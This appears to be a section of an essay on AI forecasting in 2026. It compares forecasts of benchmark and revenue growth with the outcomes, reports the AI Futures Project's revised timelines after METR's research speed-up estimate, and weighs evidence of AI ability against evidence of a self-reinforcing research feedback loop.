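So far, Shumer's comparison of AI to COVID-19 has held up better for AI's abilities than for its effects on daily life. AI progressed faster in 2026 than most forecasters had expected. But COVID-19 closed schools and offices within about three weeks of the period Shumer describes, whereas eight months after the essay, AI had caused no large changes in GDP or employment, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

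AI also differs from the early pandemic in what observers can see. In February 2020, epidemiologists knew roughly what several thousand undetected infections would lead to, but they had too few tests to find them. With AI, anyone can look up benchmark scores and company revenues, but experts disagree about how to interpret them. Early growth in AI is therefore harder to interpret than to detect, although outsiders still cannot see the newest models or measure R.

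Forecasters have underestimated the growth even when paying close attention to it. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and later compared several predictions with what happened. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
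|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were more optimistic than those of the average expert, superforecaster or member of the public, but progress was still much faster than he predicted. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

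Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts, and only one resembles exponential growth bias. Todd had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect a step of the same size to go from 10% to only 12%.

The other reason was closer to the base-rate argument. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because Todd did not know whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace, many of the forecasts fell halfway between the two. That was reasonable at the time, but it turned out to be wrong.

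Forecasters who expect strong feedback have made the opposite mistake. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI automates programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

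### Forecast revisions in November 2026

The AI Futures Project changed both its forecasts and the evidence it relied on several times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. At the time, the group's model predicted the date from METR's time horizons, which measure ability.

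By August, the group preferred to use the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers, which is one link in the feedback loop. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this speed-up "uplift" and extrapolate the doubling time of uplift minus one. They subtract one because an uplift of one means AI makes no difference. The remainder can double many times before uplift itself changes much. Four doublings take uplift from 1.01 to only 1.16, and three more take it to 2.28. The new method made the group more confident but hardly changed its forecasts.

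Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts sharply on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they name METR's report as the biggest single reason. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

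In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters in the group now expect it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% probability that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

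The group used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Research taste is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Includes further speed-up from automation? | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report as an exponential | No | Mid-2028 |
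| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | No | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | Yes | February 2027 |

The dates in the first three rows do not depend on a self-sustaining loop. A loop with R below one can raise the pace of progress to a higher steady level, which would be enough for the straight-line forecast. R matters more for what happens after a superhuman AI researcher arrives.

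The last row is the least secure because it relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model. When a result had less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, its speed-up would then be about 1.24 instead of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusions.

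A variant of the last method also required the model to match an AI speed-up of 1.2 in May, which gave later dates. Speed-ups of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November allow very different forecasts for May 2027. If feedback has levelled off, the speed-up will still be about 1.7. If it grows in a straight line, it will reach 2.2. If the part above one grows exponentially, from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, the speed-up will reach about 3.4. Experiments on exponential growth bias are a reason not to choose the straight line out of habit, but they are not evidence that this particular growth is exponential. The exponential forecast is also very sensitive to the starting figure, and falls to about 2.6 if the speed-up in May was really 1.3.

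Others besides the AI Futures Project expected superintelligence soon. Later in November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought it could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

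Patel cites METR's findings, Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, and figures from OpenAI. The top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of AI agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. If the summer lasted three months, their use doubled about once a month. But this measures how much AI they used, not how much it sped up research.

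Patel bases most of the argument on mathematics. In 2023, leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields, but thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes its models better. Patel adds that much of the progress in AI has come from persistence and combining existing ideas. One AI researcher told Patel that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have been invented two years earlier.

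In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers some of the objections readers raised to the essay. One reader who used AI every day at work was not seeing anything like the progress Patel described. Patel agrees that a lack of basic learning abilities limits current models' productivity. The reader's experience and METR's findings can both be accurate, since an AI could speed up AI research long before it can do most other jobs.

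### Forecasters who moved less

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

They disagree mainly about feedback. Erdil doubts that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through many orders of magnitude with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data. Someone can accept METR's estimate and still share this doubt, because METR measured a company whose computing power was growing, over a period in which the pace of progress only doubled.

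On the same day as the AI Futures Project's update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a nonprofit that will study recursive self-improvement, among other subjects. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they believe most tests of AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models.

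That result shows the agents could not yet carry out a whole research project to a publishable standard. It is weaker evidence about feedback, because AI can speed up a company's research without writing a good paper. But the same gap weakens Patel's argument from mathematics. If open-ended work takes up a growing share of the time as AI speeds up the rest, that work will limit how far feedback can go.

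### Evidence of ability and evidence of feedback

Evidence of ability can justify an earlier date for a given level of AI without showing that progress will accelerate. Todd's table, the Millennium Prize problem and the rejected papers are all evidence of ability. The main new evidence on feedback in November was METR's estimate for a single company. Patel, Lifland and their colleagues all relied on it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and an error in the estimate would make them all wrong in the same direction.

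Forecasters have no set of earlier feedback loops in AI research from which to calculate a base rate. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without a runaway loop, but engineers still did most of the work. Forecasters have to decide how much that history applies to AI that does a growing share of the research itself, and reasonable people can choose very different starting probabilities.

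The remaining disagreement may be smaller than it looks from the forecasts. To move from 20% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence four times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if one is not. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities are not hugely different and that either would call for a serious plan. By the rule from the disease example, reacting makes sense at 50% if delay would do at least as much harm as a false alarm, and at 20% if it would do at least four times as much.
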